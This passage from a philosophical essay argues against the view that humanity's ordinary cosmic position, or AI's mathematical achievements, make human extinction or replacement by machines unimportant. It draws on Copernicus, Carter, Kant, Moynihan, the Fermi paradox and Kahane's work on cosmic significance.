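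The rule's assumptions don't hold here either, because the discoveries of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud are not repeated trials with the same probability of a demotion. Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise, but he added that someone who understands why the Sun rises has far better grounds for expecting it tomorrow than the count of past mornings can give. Similarly, studying machines gives better grounds for judging whether they can outthink people than counting past demotions does.

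### The Copernican principle and Carter's objection

The Copernican principle is astronomers' working assumption that our position in the universe is not special. A defender might treat it as an accepted general rule that we are not special, and so see no need to count cases.

Cosmologists need to assume that our position is not special because they can observe the universe only from one small region. The faint radiation left over from the early universe looks almost the same in every direction. This could mean that matter is spread evenly on the largest scales, or that it is arranged in shells around us, like the layers of an onion. The assumption lets cosmologists set aside the second possibility and work with an even universe.

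In *Spacetime Models for Cosmology*, the philosopher of physics Weatherall (2025) considers what the principle means. One reading is that the universe has a privileged location, such as a geometric centre "or a position of divine favor", and that the Earth is not there. The decentering argument needs this reading, but Weatherall finds it obscure and very weak. "It is not clear what, if anything, would follow", he writes, from the Earth's being or not being in such a place.

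According to Weatherall, cosmologists mostly use other ideas, which he and his colleague Chris Smeenk have distinguished from one another. Cosmologists assume that the laws of physics found nearby also hold elsewhere. For example, when a distant star's light has a spectrum like the Sun's, they infer that similar nuclear reactions power it. They also assume that very large regions resemble one another statistically, and that the universe is not arranged to mislead them. Finally, they allow for how our position and motion affect what we see. Weatherall thinks this last idea is closest to what Copernicus achieved, because Copernicus showed that the Sun would appear to circle the Earth even if the Earth were the one moving. On this version, every position is special because the view from each is different.

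These are rules of method, and cosmologists can give them up if they lead to bad predictions. Some have considered doing so, and one proposal explained the apparent acceleration of the universe's expansion by placing the Earth near the middle of an enormous void. If that proposal had succeeded, it would have put humanity back near a centre.

Cosmologists disagree about how well the evidence supports the cosmological principle. *Cosmology without the cosmological principle* (2026) calls it "a completely philosophical assumption" with no observational support, because we cannot travel far enough to compare the view from elsewhere. This goes too far, since an assumption can gain support when its predictions turn out right. In *Testing the Cosmological Principle on Gigaparsec Scales*, Wang and Huang (2025) looked for large-scale unevenness after other researchers reported hints that one half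 of the sky differs from the other. Such a division would put us in a privileged position, on the plane between the halves. Their data came from exploding stars, gravitational waves and the delays between multiple images of the same distant object, and were consistent with a uniform universe over distances of billions of light years. They tested only for broad patterns, so they could have missed smaller irregularities.

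Nobody's view of human extinction should depend on whether better data would show that we are on a plane dividing two unlike halves of the universe. Such a finding would give parents no new reason to care about their children.

At an astronomy symposium in Cracow in September 1973, held to honour the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth, the physicist Brandon Carter objected to what he called "exaggerated subservience" to the Copernican principle. In the published version of the talk, *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, he agreed that we must not assume without reason that we are at the centre. But he argued that people had stretched this into a "most questionable dogma", that our situation cannot be privileged in any sense. Observers need suitable temperatures and chemicals, which most of the universe lacks, so our situation is "inevitably privileged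 to some extent". He called this the anthropic principle.

Ignoring this point, which can sound trivial, had led the physicist Paul Dirac into a mistake. He was struck by a coincidence between two huge numbers. The electrical attraction between the particles in an atom is about 10⁴⁰ times as strong as the gravitational attraction. The age of the universe, measured in the time light takes to cross such a particle, is also roughly 10⁴⁰. Because the universe keeps aging, the match would be temporary unless gravity weakened at the same rate, so Dirac proposed that it does.

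In 1961 Robert Dicke gave another explanation. Life needs heavy elements, which form inside stars, so nobody could have compared the numbers before some stars had lived and died. Much later, most stars will have burned out. Observers should therefore expect the universe to be about as old as a typical star gets, and the strength of gravity governs how long stars last. The two numbers match because we can exist only when they do. Dirac had tacitly, and wrongly, treated the present as a typical moment. Carter (2004) reports in *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* that later work showed "rather conclusively" that gravity does not weaken as Dirac predicted.

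Carter presents his principle as a compromise between assuming that we are at the centre and assuming that our surroundings are a fair sample of everything. He proposes that we treat ourselves as a random choice among observers, not among places. Critics have called the principle a tautology, and Ellis replies that allowing for how a sample was selected is an ordinary and important part of science. The stronger version, which explains the constants of nature by supposing many universes with different constants, is much more controversial. Ellis regards those universes, which Dicke's argument does not need, as basically untestable.

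Carter's principle gives humans no special dignity either. He came to regret the word "anthropic" because it suggests that only humans count, whereas he meant to include any observers with comparable intellects. A position is privileged in his sense if observers can exist there, so a thinking machine would occupy a privileged position too.

Carter also applied the principle to the future of humanity. If we are typical members of our civilisation, we are unlikely to have been born exceptionally early in its history, so we should not expect vastly more people to come after us than came before. He concluded that human numbers would either collapse fairly soon or gradually decline. The physicist Freeman Dyson rejected this reasoning, and Carter accused him of wishful thinking. Even if Carter is right, his argument is only a forecast of how long humanity will last, and it gives no reason to think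 that humanity's end would not be a loss.

### What machines have shown about intelligence

The claim that people are losing first place in intelligence can be supported without appealing to Copernicus. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it in *Lean verification of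 the Riemann Hypothesis*.

A month earlier, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) described a method for solving a basic problem in logic much faster than most experts thought possible. A Claude model had found the core of the method with no human input. The method refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other results in computer science relied on.

In their February 2026 paper, Cambria and colleagues avoided claims of broad "cognitive superiority" and referred instead to strong performance on particular tasks under specified conditions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show superiority at everything, but mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 150 years, and research mathematics was among the best examples of what only human minds could do.

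The conclusion of step 3 is right about intelligence, at least in mathematics, although the induction gives no support for it. This episode is also a clearer case of demotion than the ones on Freud's list. People believed that nothing else on Earth could outdo them at abstract reasoning, many were proud of it, and the same measure of ability applies before and after. Anyone who followed Comte in basing human dignity on discovery has more reason to worry about Claude's abilities than about Copernicus's theory.

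But the proof is evidence of a machine's ability to find a chain of reasoning that people had failed to find. It does not show that the machine enjoyed finding it, that anything matters to the machine, or what would be lost if the people who had been looking for the proof were gone. On 19 November no human had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody thought that made human life less worth continuing.

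Medieval Christians would have found it odd to think humans must be the cleverest beings in the universe to matter. Aquinas held that the heavens serve human beings, and he also believed in countless angels who grasp at once what people have to work out step by step.

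## How belief in inhabited worlds made extinction seem unimportant

By the eighteenth century, many educated Europeans believed in people on other planets as well as in angels. Some of them concluded that the end of our world would hardly matter, because the universe held so many other beings like us. Proponents of the decentering argument recommend much the same indifference, but few people today would accept this earlier reason for it.

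### The principle of plenitude

The principle of plenitude, which Lovejoy named in *The Great Chain of Being*, is the idea that whatever can exist does exist at some place or time. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, describes several versions of it in 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*. In the mildest, whatever can happen will happen. In a stronger version, it will also keep happening, and in the strongest, everything possible is happening now.

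Moynihan argues that ancient philosophers generally took "possible" to mean "sometimes happens", whereas most people today think that many things could happen but never will. If the ancient philosophers were right, no species could disappear for good. Humans are possible because they exist now, so if they died out, they would eventually exist again. This reasoning does not require humans to be valuable. The Roman poet Lucretius thought that our world would one day fall apart, but he also wrote that nothing in the universe is the only one of its kind, and that other worlds must have their own peoples. Christian writers added a claim about value, that God had made the world as full of good things as it could be.

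After Copernicus, this principle could be applied to many more worlds. If the Earth is a planet, the other planets may resemble it, and if the stars are suns, they may have planets too. Believers in plenitude reasoned that a generous creator would hardly leave them all bare. Fontenelle's *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds* described such inhabited planets. Galileo's Simplicio had asked whom so much empty space could serve, and believers in plenitude could answer that other people lived in it. In the mid-eighteenth century the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, thought it worthier to suppose rational beings everywhere than to reduce the universe to "a profound solitude". The astronomer Edmond Halley even proposed that the Earth was hollow and inhabited inside.

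Nobody had seen any inhabitants of other worlds. People inferred their existence from a single inhabited planet, Earth, and from a belief about what would be fitting. Sorel had said that this kind of argument settles nothing.

### Wright and Kant on the loss of a world

In 1750 the English astronomer Thomas Wright published a series of letters on the structure of the universe. He explained the Milky Way as an effect of our position inside a wide, thin layer of stars. An observer in such a layer sees scattered stars when looking out through either face and a crowded band of light when looking along the layer.

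Wright also told the dethronement story. He wrote that human ignorance had put the Earth at the centre, that the Sun had since replaced it with as little justification, and that this ought to humble anyone capable of reason. He estimated that at least ten million stars lay within view and assumed each had six planets, the number then known to circle the Sun. That made sixty million worlds, which he supposed were full of mortal human beings. He wrote that the ruin of a world like ours might be no more to the Creator than a common accident is to us, and that such doomsdays might be as frequent as births and deaths are on Earth. He found the idea cheerful and wondered why it did not make everyone an astronomer.

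In *Aliens used to keep our fear of extinction at bay* (Popular Science, 2019), Moynihan says Wright thought the destruction of our planet would matter as little as births and deaths do. Wright was a little more careful than that, since he mentioned births and deaths to show how often worlds might end, and he was guessing how the end of one would look to God, not to the people living on it. He was also cheerful because he thought that seeing so many worlds must convince people of their own immortality, so the inhabitants of a ruined planet would not really be lost.

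Five years later Immanuel Kant, who had read about Wright's theory, explained in physical terms how a world could be lost. In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens*, he argued that attraction and repulsion had formed the stars and planets out of scattered matter. In his account, order began at a centre and is still spreading outward, so the oldest worlds, near the centre, decay first while new ones form at the edge. He compared nature to a phoenix. When a system's motions run down, its planets fall into its sun, and the blaze scatters the matter widely enough for a new system to form.

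Kant concluded that the destruction of a world is no real loss for nature. A single cold day kills countless flowers and insects, and we hardly miss them. He thought that humanity, though it seems to be the masterpiece of creation, was no exception, "because producing humanity cost nature nothing". Floods and earthquakes wipe out whole peoples without seeming to harm nature. Kant advised his readers to get used to such destruction, and even to look at it with a kind of pleasure.

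The effort needed to make something is a poor guide to its worth, though, and the loss of a world would harm its inhabitants rather than nature. The earthquake that destroyed much of Lisbon that November may have left nature as rich as before, but the people of Lisbon lost a great deal.

Kant himself was not satisfied with this consolation. He wrote that the spectacle of so much mortality cannot content the soul, which wants to know the being behind it all. He then imagined the immortal soul standing on a height and watching the ruins of nature rush past below. Someone who believes this can be calm about the end of the world. But Wright's and Kant's calm depended on belief in both an afterlife and other inhabited planets, so their reasons for it are not available to a person who expects no afterlife and knows of no other inhabited planets.

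### Diderot's doubts about a second humanity

Denis Diderot, the French philosopher and editor of the *Encyclopédie*, did not believe in an immortal soul. At a dinner party in the 1760s, according to *Popular Science*, someone asked him whether humans would die out. He said they would, but that after several million years the "biped animal who carries the name man" would return.

Diderot was less confident in a dialogue he wrote in 1769. In it, he asks his friend, the mathematician Jean d'Alembert, to let him skip a few million years and put out the Sun. Plants, animals and people die. If the Sun is lit again, he says, life will begin again too, but he won't swear that any of today's species will be among the new ones. D'Alembert asks why the same elements should not produce the same results. Diderot answers that everything in nature is connected, so anyone who brings back one moment of the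 past has to make a new world.

The dinner-party remark is therefore weaker evidence of Diderot's beliefs than it looks. He had noticed the main difficulty with expecting humans to return, which is that they came from a long series of particular events that might not happen again.

### Moynihan's history of extinction

In *X-Risk* (2020), Moynihan argues that people could see human extinction as a grave loss only once they stopped assuming that minds like ours exist elsewhere or would return. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020), a timeline adapted from the book, calls the attitude of 1600 to 1800 "cosmic nonchalance". People had long expected the world to end, but in a religious apocalypse God completes the moral order, whereas after an extinction the universe carries on with nobody left to find meaning in it.

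Moynihan's best evidence comes from people who accepted that catastrophes destroy species but still saw no permanent loss. Robert Hooke, the English natural philosopher, held that earthquakes had wiped out several kinds of creature. Halley suggested that a comet could have destroyed everything alive. Moynihan shows that both men assumed humanity would reappear after each disaster, and that Hooke imagined a perhaps more learned civilisation had come before ours.

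In 1750 the French surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat described similar cycles of ruin and renewal but did not say whether people would return after the next one. A shocked reviewer demanded that he say. Le Cat replied that enough men and animals already lay buried to satisfy the curiosity of the new world's inhabitants, "if there be any". The reviewer had calmly accepted the destruction of the world and was upset only that Le Cat had not promised a new population.

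Fossils made such promises harder to believe. By 1800 the French naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species. Even so, in the 1830s the geologist Charles Lyell thought that the iguanodon might return if the right conditions returned. By the late 1850s he admitted in his private notebooks that the same law of extinction must apply to humans and animals, though he still expected more intellectual beings to follow us. In a review of *X-Risk*, Kritika Maheshwari also mentions Dollo's law, the principle that organisms never return to a former state, even in identical conditions. On this principle, a universe that kept producing living things would still not produce *Homo sapiens* again.

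The first writers to give up the assumption that other worlds were inhabited saw extinction differently. In the 1770s the French materialist Baron d'Holbach ridiculed the idea that other planets hold beings like us, and wrote that our species would disappear for good if the Earth were destroyed. In Mary Shelley's 1826 novel *The Last Man*, a plague kills humanity and the rest of nature carries on.

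### Objections to Moynihan's account

Moynihan's timeline suggests that belief in plenitude does not fully explain why extinction seemed unimportant. The first novel about a last man appeared in 1805, but belief that humanlike beings would inevitably evolve again was still strong in 1918. For more than a century, people wrote about human extinction as a tragedy while many of their contemporaries expected a replacement. Moynihan also attributes growing concern about extinction to geology, population science and the mathematics of risk, and he thinks extinction became a pressing concern only with nuclear weapons.

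Moynihan also makes the stronger claim that earlier people could not even have thought of human extinction in the modern sense. He told 80,000 Hours that those who have studied the principle of plenitude agree that it was the main way of understanding possibility until the late Middle Ages. But Lovejoy thought Aristotle had rejected the principle, because Aristotle wrote that what can exist need not exist. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka later argued that Lovejoy had misread Aristotle. Since scholars disagree about Aristotle, whom Moynihan treats as a leading example, the principle was probably less universal than he suggests.

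Moynihan says he would change his mind if somebody found an author of 300 BC with as much insight into humanity's future as Toby Ord, a present-day philosopher of existential risk. This test is very lenient on his claim, as he concedes. An ancient author who merely thought that humans might vanish forever, and cared, would refute the claim that nobody could think it.

Torres gives a rival history centred on religion in *Human Extinction* (2023). Torres argues that Christians could not conceive of human extinction because they believed that people have immortal souls and an essential part in God's plan. The idea became widely intelligible in the nineteenth century, when religious belief weakened and the second law of thermodynamics gave physicists reason to think that the Earth must eventually become uninhabitable.

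Lucretius is a problem for Torres's explanation, since he denied that the soul survives death but still expected nature to replace what was lost. Wright and Kant fit it rather well. Moynihan cites Wright for his belief in other worlds, but Wright and Kant both turned to the immortal soul for their deepest consolation, so we can't tell from their texts which belief did more to keep them calm.

In *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of *X-Risk*, Tyler Harper (2021) objects that ideas about extinction and how to prevent it have a dark history. This history is a reason to be suspicious of some proposals for preventing extinction, but it does not settle whether extinction would be a loss.

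These disputes are about what made people start to worry. Whatever the cause, Wright and Kant based their conclusion that the Earth's loss was unimportant on both its ordinary position and their belief that something would compensate for the loss.

### How likely we are to be alone

Whether minds exist beyond Earth is now partly a scientific question. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was, meaning extraterrestrials. If civilisations are common, some should have travelled or sent signals far enough for us to notice, but we have seen no sign of them.

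Some people answer that civilisations tend to destroy themselves first, which would be a bad sign for ours. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord point out that this explanation works only if self-destruction is extremely reliable. If there were millions of civilisations and 99% destroyed themselves, tens of thousands would remain.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" traces the puzzle to a mistake in handling uncertainty. Astronomers estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form, the share of suitable planets on which life begins and how long a civilisation sends signals. People usually put in a single best guess for each factor, even when they have very little idea of the true value.

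Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use a simplified example to show what goes wrong when one multiplies best guesses together. In it, the chance of a civilisation at any given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, which makes the chance 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is practically zero. But if one draws all nine values at random for each of many galaxies, about a fifth of the galaxies are empty, because a few very low values are enough to bring the product down. The average is still 100, because some galaxies are extremely crowded.

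They then replaced the invented ranges with ranges meant to reflect what scientists know. The greatest uncertainty was about how often life begins, where their range spanned many powers of ten. After accounting for the fact that we have detected no other civilizations, they put the probability that we are alone in our galaxy between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe between 39% and 85%. These figures mostly reflect ignorance, and better knowledge of how life begins could change them greatly in either direction. But they show that the lack of detections needs no special explanation, so it gives us no reason to expect that we will destroy ourselves.

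An older argument gives a more definite reason to think that intelligence is rare. In 1983 Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of roughly ten billion years. He saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would probably have appeared much earlier. He inferred that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, and that we are one of the rare cases where it evolved in time.

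In the "hard steps" model that grew out of this argument, life has to pass through *n* very unlikely stages in order, such as the origin of complex cells. If each stage has a small and constant chance of happening in any given period, the probability of completing all of them by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time *T*. Among the few planets that succeed, the average time left at the end is

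*T* / (*n* + 1).

Carter's figures imply that about half of *T* remains, which suggests one hard step, or perhaps two. Later estimates give the Earth only about another billion habitable years out of some five and a half billion, which suggests four or five. The more hard steps there are, the fewer planets complete them all.

Daniel Mills and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reject Carter's assumption that the pace of evolution is independent of the state of the planet. Large animals need a lot of oxygen, for example, and for most of the Earth's history the air had too little. Humans may have appeared about as soon as conditions allowed, without extraordinary luck. Mills and colleagues also doubt that the supposed hard steps happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a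 trace, or the first to succeed may have prevented others from following.

If they are right, there is one less reason to think intelligence is rare, but it could still be rare. Conditions on other planets may take longer to become suitable, or may never become suitable, and nobody yet knows how often life begins.

### What the number of minds changes

A planet can be exceptional even if its star is ordinary, but the decentering argument treats every discovery that our position is ordinary as a reason to think that we matter less. Someone might care only that there are beings somewhere who can do science, make music and wonder about right and wrong. If the galaxy is full of such beings, the loss of humanity would make little difference to that person. If we are the only ones, it would end everything they care about, even though Earth's other animals would still be here. The philosopher Guy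 Kahane has argued along these lines that being alone would make us matter more.

Indifference to human extinction based on belief in many inhabited worlds is a gamble, because the evidence for such worlds is so uncertain. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that we are alone must also accept an even chance that human extinction would be an enormous loss by their own standard.

For people who care about human beings in particular, human extinction matters whether or not other worlds are inhabited. Torres distinguishes going extinct, which could involve billions of deaths, from being extinct, the state that follows. A thriving civilisation near another star would not make those deaths less terrible or preserve human languages.

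Artificial successors could play the part that other planets played for Wright and Kant, keeping the universe supplied with minds after we are gone. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) argues similarly that a world without beings of human form could still have our values. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who calls future AIs "literally our descendants". On this view, the rarer minds are, the more it matters that we have successors, as Faggella's image of the flame also suggests.

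But the rarity of minds is not a reason for humans to disappear. Ćirković himself emphasises that new forms of life need not drive out old ones, since bacteria kept flourishing after more complex cells evolved. Someone who fears that minds are rare should prefer both humans and their successors to exist, because minds are less likely to disappear entirely if there are two kinds.

If we were alone and our successors had no experiences, replacing us with them could leave the galaxy without anyone capable of caring what happened in it. Wright had no evidence that his sixty million worlds of people existed, but he knew what those people would be like because he imagined them as human. We can build machines to succeed us, but we do not know whether they would experience anything.

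## From a place in the universe to worth

Wright and Kant relied on other inhabited worlds and immortal souls to make the loss of the Earth bearable. The decentering argument contains no such consolation. Step 4 infers humanity's worth directly from its position in the universe, which requires a further premise that people who make the argument seldom state.

### The missing premise

Scientists have found that the Earth is tiny and not at the centre of the universe, and that human beings descend from other animals, appeared late and will not last for ever. These are facts about humanity's position and history. The conclusion that humanity has no special worth is a claim about value, and it does not follow from these facts alone. David Hume made a similar complaint in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that writers on morals kept passing from what is to what ought to be without explaining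 how.

Facts still count in moral arguments. A dog's broken leg is a reason to take it to a vet, but only given a second premise, so obvious that nobody bothers to say it, that a dog's pain is bad. The decentering argument needs a second premise too:

1. Humanity lacks some property F.
2. Only things with F have special worth.
3. So humanity has no special worth.

The usual candidates for F are a central location, great size, long duration, uniqueness and having a purpose. Scientists can establish the first line, that humanity lacks F, if F is, say, being at the centre of the universe. But scientific evidence doesn't bear on the second line, that only things with F have worth. The word "only" is essential, because if being central were just one way of having worth, humanity might have worth in some other way. We can refute the second line by finding something that lacks F and plainly matters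 as much as things that have it.

### Location and size

Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, uses pain to test the first two candidates. Pain is bad because of how it feels, so it is equally bad in the middle of the universe and in a corner of it, and for Gulliver and a Lilliputian. He adds that religious believers considered God important without ever thinking that God sat at the centre of the universe. Also, if special worth depended on a central location, nothing would have it, including machines, because the expanding universe has no centre.

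In a 1925 paper for a discussion society called the Apostles, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey said that, unlike some of his friends, he did not feel small because of the size of the heavens (quoted in Mellor, 1978, *Better than the Stars*). Stars "cannot think or love", and those abilities impressed him much more than size did. He joked that he took no credit for weighing nearly seventeen stone (about 107 kilograms). The joke is also a counterexample to the idea that size gives things worth, since that idea would make Ramsey worth more than his thinner friends.

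Ramsey then said that his picture of the world was drawn in perspective, with people in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits. He admitted that he did not really believe in astronomy, except as a complicated description of human and perhaps animal sensations. A critic could object that it is easy to feel unimpressed by stars if one doubts that they exist, but Ramsey's first point, that the stars cannot love, holds even if they are as real and enormous as astronomers think.

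Bertrand Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, quotes Ramsey's remark as an expression of what he himself did not feel, and says that the world of astronomy dominated his imagination. He felt tiny beside the galaxies but saw that this implied nothing about worth. He also wrote that there was no reason to worship mere size, since Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus.

Kahane allows that some things owe part of their value to their relations with other things, so a person's value could logically shrink as the known universe grows, but he sees no reason why it would. People build large monuments because large things impress us and are hard to make, but few would prefer an immense dung heap to a diamond.

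### Duration and Nagel's "The Absurd"

People often say that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel (1971) replies in *The Absurd* that, if so, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that what we do now will not matter then.

This reply is clever but not conclusive. If "matter" means "have an effect", what we do now can matter to the distant future, but not the other way round. Nagel's second reply is better. Even if what we do now would matter in a million years, that could make a difference only if it mattered at all, which is the point in dispute. Anyone who claims to know that a person's present misery will not matter in a million years has already assumed that it does not matter at all.

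He also argues that if a life of seventy years is absurd, an eternal one would be infinitely absurd, and that a life that is absurd at our present size would be no less so if we filled the universe. Ordinary reasons for acting also don't depend on a distant result. It makes sense to take an aspirin for a headache, or to stop a child from putting a hand on a hot stove, even though everyone involved will be dead within a century or so.

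A premise about duration would be an odd one for a successionist to rely on, because if lasting longer made a species worth more, ending humanity early would deprive it of worth. The premise would also limit the worth of the machines, since they would not last forever either.

Nagel still thinks that people who talk about their smallness are trying to express something true. We cannot help taking our lives seriously, but we can also step back and notice that our seriousness rests on standards we have never questioned and could defend only by appealing to those same standards. He thinks life is absurd because we go on being serious anyway. A mouse's life is not absurd, because the mouse cannot see that it is only a mouse. Our small size and short lives are metaphors for stepping back, in which we feign "a nebula's-eye view".

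According to Nagel, a person who steps back from human life finds no standards at all, rather than discovering what is really important and seeing how badly humans compare with it. Stepping back therefore gives no basis for ranking machines above people. Nagel adds that if people seek meaning in something larger, such as a revolution or the progress of science, they can step back from that and doubt it too. Schmidhuber advised his listeners to be content as a stepping stone towards greater complexity, but if human life needs a justification from outside, complexity needs one too.

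### Uniqueness and purpose

Rarity makes some things more valuable. Kahane's example is a broken antique statue, which is more precious if few others like it survive. But rarity adds to value the statue already had, and it doesn't make a dull parking regulation interesting when only one copy survives. People don't have to be unique to have worth, since nobody thinks that an identical twin is worth less than an only child.

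Being made for a purpose does not give us worth either. Nagel imagines that other creatures had bred the human race for food. Our lives would then have a purpose, but we would still not know whether those creatures' lives had any significance, and it is hard to see how being their food would give our lives meaning for us. If being made for a purpose were what gave things worth, a toaster would have worth and a child conceived by accident would have none, which is absurd.

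The philosopher Tim Mulgan has explored the possibility that the universe has a purpose unrelated to human beings. LSE's *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?* presents this as the most unsettling option, because it means that we don't matter "but something else does". It also advises being especially wary of "self-aggrandizing leaps", meaning comforting conclusions either that we matter or that nothing does. The warning is fair, but a universe could exist for the sake of something else without our being worthless, just as nurses matter in a hospital that exists for its patients.

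### Kahane on being the only valuable thing

None of these properties fills the gap between a place in the universe and worth, yet the feeling of insignificance is common and persists when someone points this out. Many philosophers, including Bernard Williams, have treated it as confused. Kahane thinks the feeling makes sense and that people who have it are asking about significance, which he distinguishes from value.

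On his account, something is significant if it has, or brings about, enough value to deserve attention, given everything else in view. A stain on your suit is a nuisance, but it would be wrong to fuss about it after witnessing a terrible accident. The stain is as bad as it was before, but it no longer deserves attention. Similarly, an incident that fills pages of the *Didcot Gazette* may get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and no mention in the annals of England. People expect this to continue as they widen the view, until humanity deserves no attention on the scale of the universe.

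Kahane argues that the comparison fails at the last stage. Histories of England leave out Didcot because so much happened to other people in England, but as far as anyone knows, nothing happens to anybody between the galaxies. One sufferer among many may be overlooked, but if there is only one, it makes no difference whether they are in a closet or a vast empty hall. A distant observer might miss small things, but someone who takes the cosmic standpoint has no reason to overlook them, because that standpoint takes everything into account.

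In later work, Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, set the argument out in numbered steps. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. How important something is within a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the total intrinsic value there, compared with other things in the domain.
2. So cosmic importance depends on how much difference something makes to the total value of the universe.
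3. If only one thing in the universe has intrinsic value, the value of the universe just is the value of that thing, which therefore makes the greatest possible difference.
4. Life on Earth has intrinsic value.
5. So if nothing beyond the Earth has intrinsic value, life on Earth is cosmically important.

"Intrinsic" here means value a thing has in itself, apart from its usefulness. Hardly anyone rejects the fourth step, since even a pessimist who thinks life is mostly suffering gives it negative value. The "if" in the conclusion is doubtful, because other minds may exist, and some people think beautiful landscapes have value even when nobody sees them. If those people are right, the universe contains trillions of splendid canyons that have value, and our significance, as Kahane puts it, "would be crushed by beauty". He answers that a God choosing between a universe of unseen canyons and a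 dull one with sentient life should obviously choose the second. That seems right, and it is enough for his purpose, because unseen beauty can have some value as long as sentient life has far more.

The argument concerns all life on Earth. To apply it to humans in particular, Kahane adds the widely held premise that human intelligence makes possible a greater kind of value. He also argues that we could be the most important thing in the universe only if there is no God, because our value would be negligible beside that of a perfect being. This reverses the usual view of religion, since many people think that we can matter only if God exists.

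Kahane's conclusion helps defenders of human continuity less than it seems to. Importance can be bad. If we are alone and create hell on Earth, he says, we make the universe itself bad. He also thinks it is good that beings like us exist, but "not especially important that these beings would be us humans". He was thinking there of beings who might have evolved in our place, and he added that now we are here, we are not at all easy to replace if life is rare. Somebody who could build minds as valuable as ours might disagree that we are hard to replace. Kahane's argument gives that person a strong reason to keep the universe from losing all its minds, but no reason to keep human ones.

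Kahane thinks that if we are not alone, our significance shrinks drastically, and it would make little difference whether we continued to exist. Suppose, using Wright's numbers, that there are sixty million inhabited worlds, all equally valuable. The Earth then contributes one part in sixty million of the total value, whereas it would contribute all of it if it were the only inhabited world. But if the values of worlds simply add up, the universe loses the same amount when the Earth dies in either case, because the size of the loss doesn't depend on what exists elsewhere.

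Kahane applies his view to individuals too, and concludes that because there are billions of other people, each of us is "terrestrially insignificant". Rivka Weinberg (2026) objects in *The Meaning of It All* that significance is partly intrinsic as well as relative, so killing a person isn't insignificant just because there are so many others. Kahane can reply that he never denied the victim's value. But he also says that insignificant things are not important enough to care about, and a murder in a crowded city certainly is. Weinberg's objection therefore succeeds against his definition, but not against his comparative point that a person or a planet makes up a larger share of what matters when there are fewer other things that matter.

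### Hughes on causal power

Hughes (2017, *Do we matter in the cosmos?*) thinks that Kahane has misidentified what troubles people. Writers who lament our insignificance, such as Pascal, describe how little space and time we occupy. None of the writers Hughes quotes mentions possible rivals on other planets, which would be strange if rivals were the problem. Hughes reports that he feels no less insignificant when he imagines a barren universe than when he imagines a crowded one, and if anything more so.

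Hughes suggests that people are troubled by their lack of power. Something can be significant without having any value, good or bad. Suppose a tropical storm meets warm, moist air offshore, becomes a hurricane and strikes uninhabited land, harming no person or animal. A meteorologist would still call the warm air significant because it helped cause the hurricane. In this causal sense, we are insignificant on the scale of the universe, whether or not anyone else lives in it. To support his diagnosis, Hughes imagines that we could steer distant stars and change the course of the universe to suit our purposes, and he doubts that we would still feel small.

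Hughes's historical evidence is weak. He says that most of our predecessors believed in a rather small universe with the Earth at its centre, which would explain why they did not feel as we do. But educated people had known since antiquity that the Earth was tiny, and the thought already embarrassed the general Scipio in Cicero's work. Hughes's more personal evidence is stronger, because many people probably would feel better if they could move stars.

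That explains only where the feeling comes from. Hughes denies that it should worry anyone, because power is valuable only as a means, and the things we care about most, such as friendship, justice and music, hardly depend on controlling other galaxies. He regards despair over our lack of power as a form of narcissism. In the Irish Times interview *Does the scale of the universe make human life pointless?*, he grants that humanity may be significant in value even in the grand scheme of things. He and Kahane disagree about the object of the feeling, but neither thinks our smallness gives us a reason to care less about human beings.

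In his later paper, Kahane replies that Hughes's example mixes power with value, since people who could bend the universe to their purposes would presumably use that power for something worthwhile. He imagines instead a device that changes the orbits of countless planets that have no life and never could. Moving them one way is no better than moving them another. Using the device might be fun for a while, but nobody would do it in the hope of finally mattering. If it is pointless for Sisyphus to roll one rock up a hill forever, rolling billions of them across the universe is just as pointless.

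The example also applies to de Garis's artilects, which are supposed to matter because they could travel through the cosmos and reshape it. An artilect that rearranged lifeless planets would have vast power but make nothing better. If it used its power to create happiness or knowledge, the happiness or knowledge would be what mattered, and human beings are capable of both.

A view that combines these two says that cosmic importance requires a large effect on value across a large part of the universe. The philosopher David Benatar appears to hold something like this, since he argues that we have no significance beyond our planet because nothing we do has any effect beyond it. Glasgow (2025), in *The Significance Impulse*, also thinks that we are too small, short-lived and weak to be cosmically important, but that this is nothing to regret.

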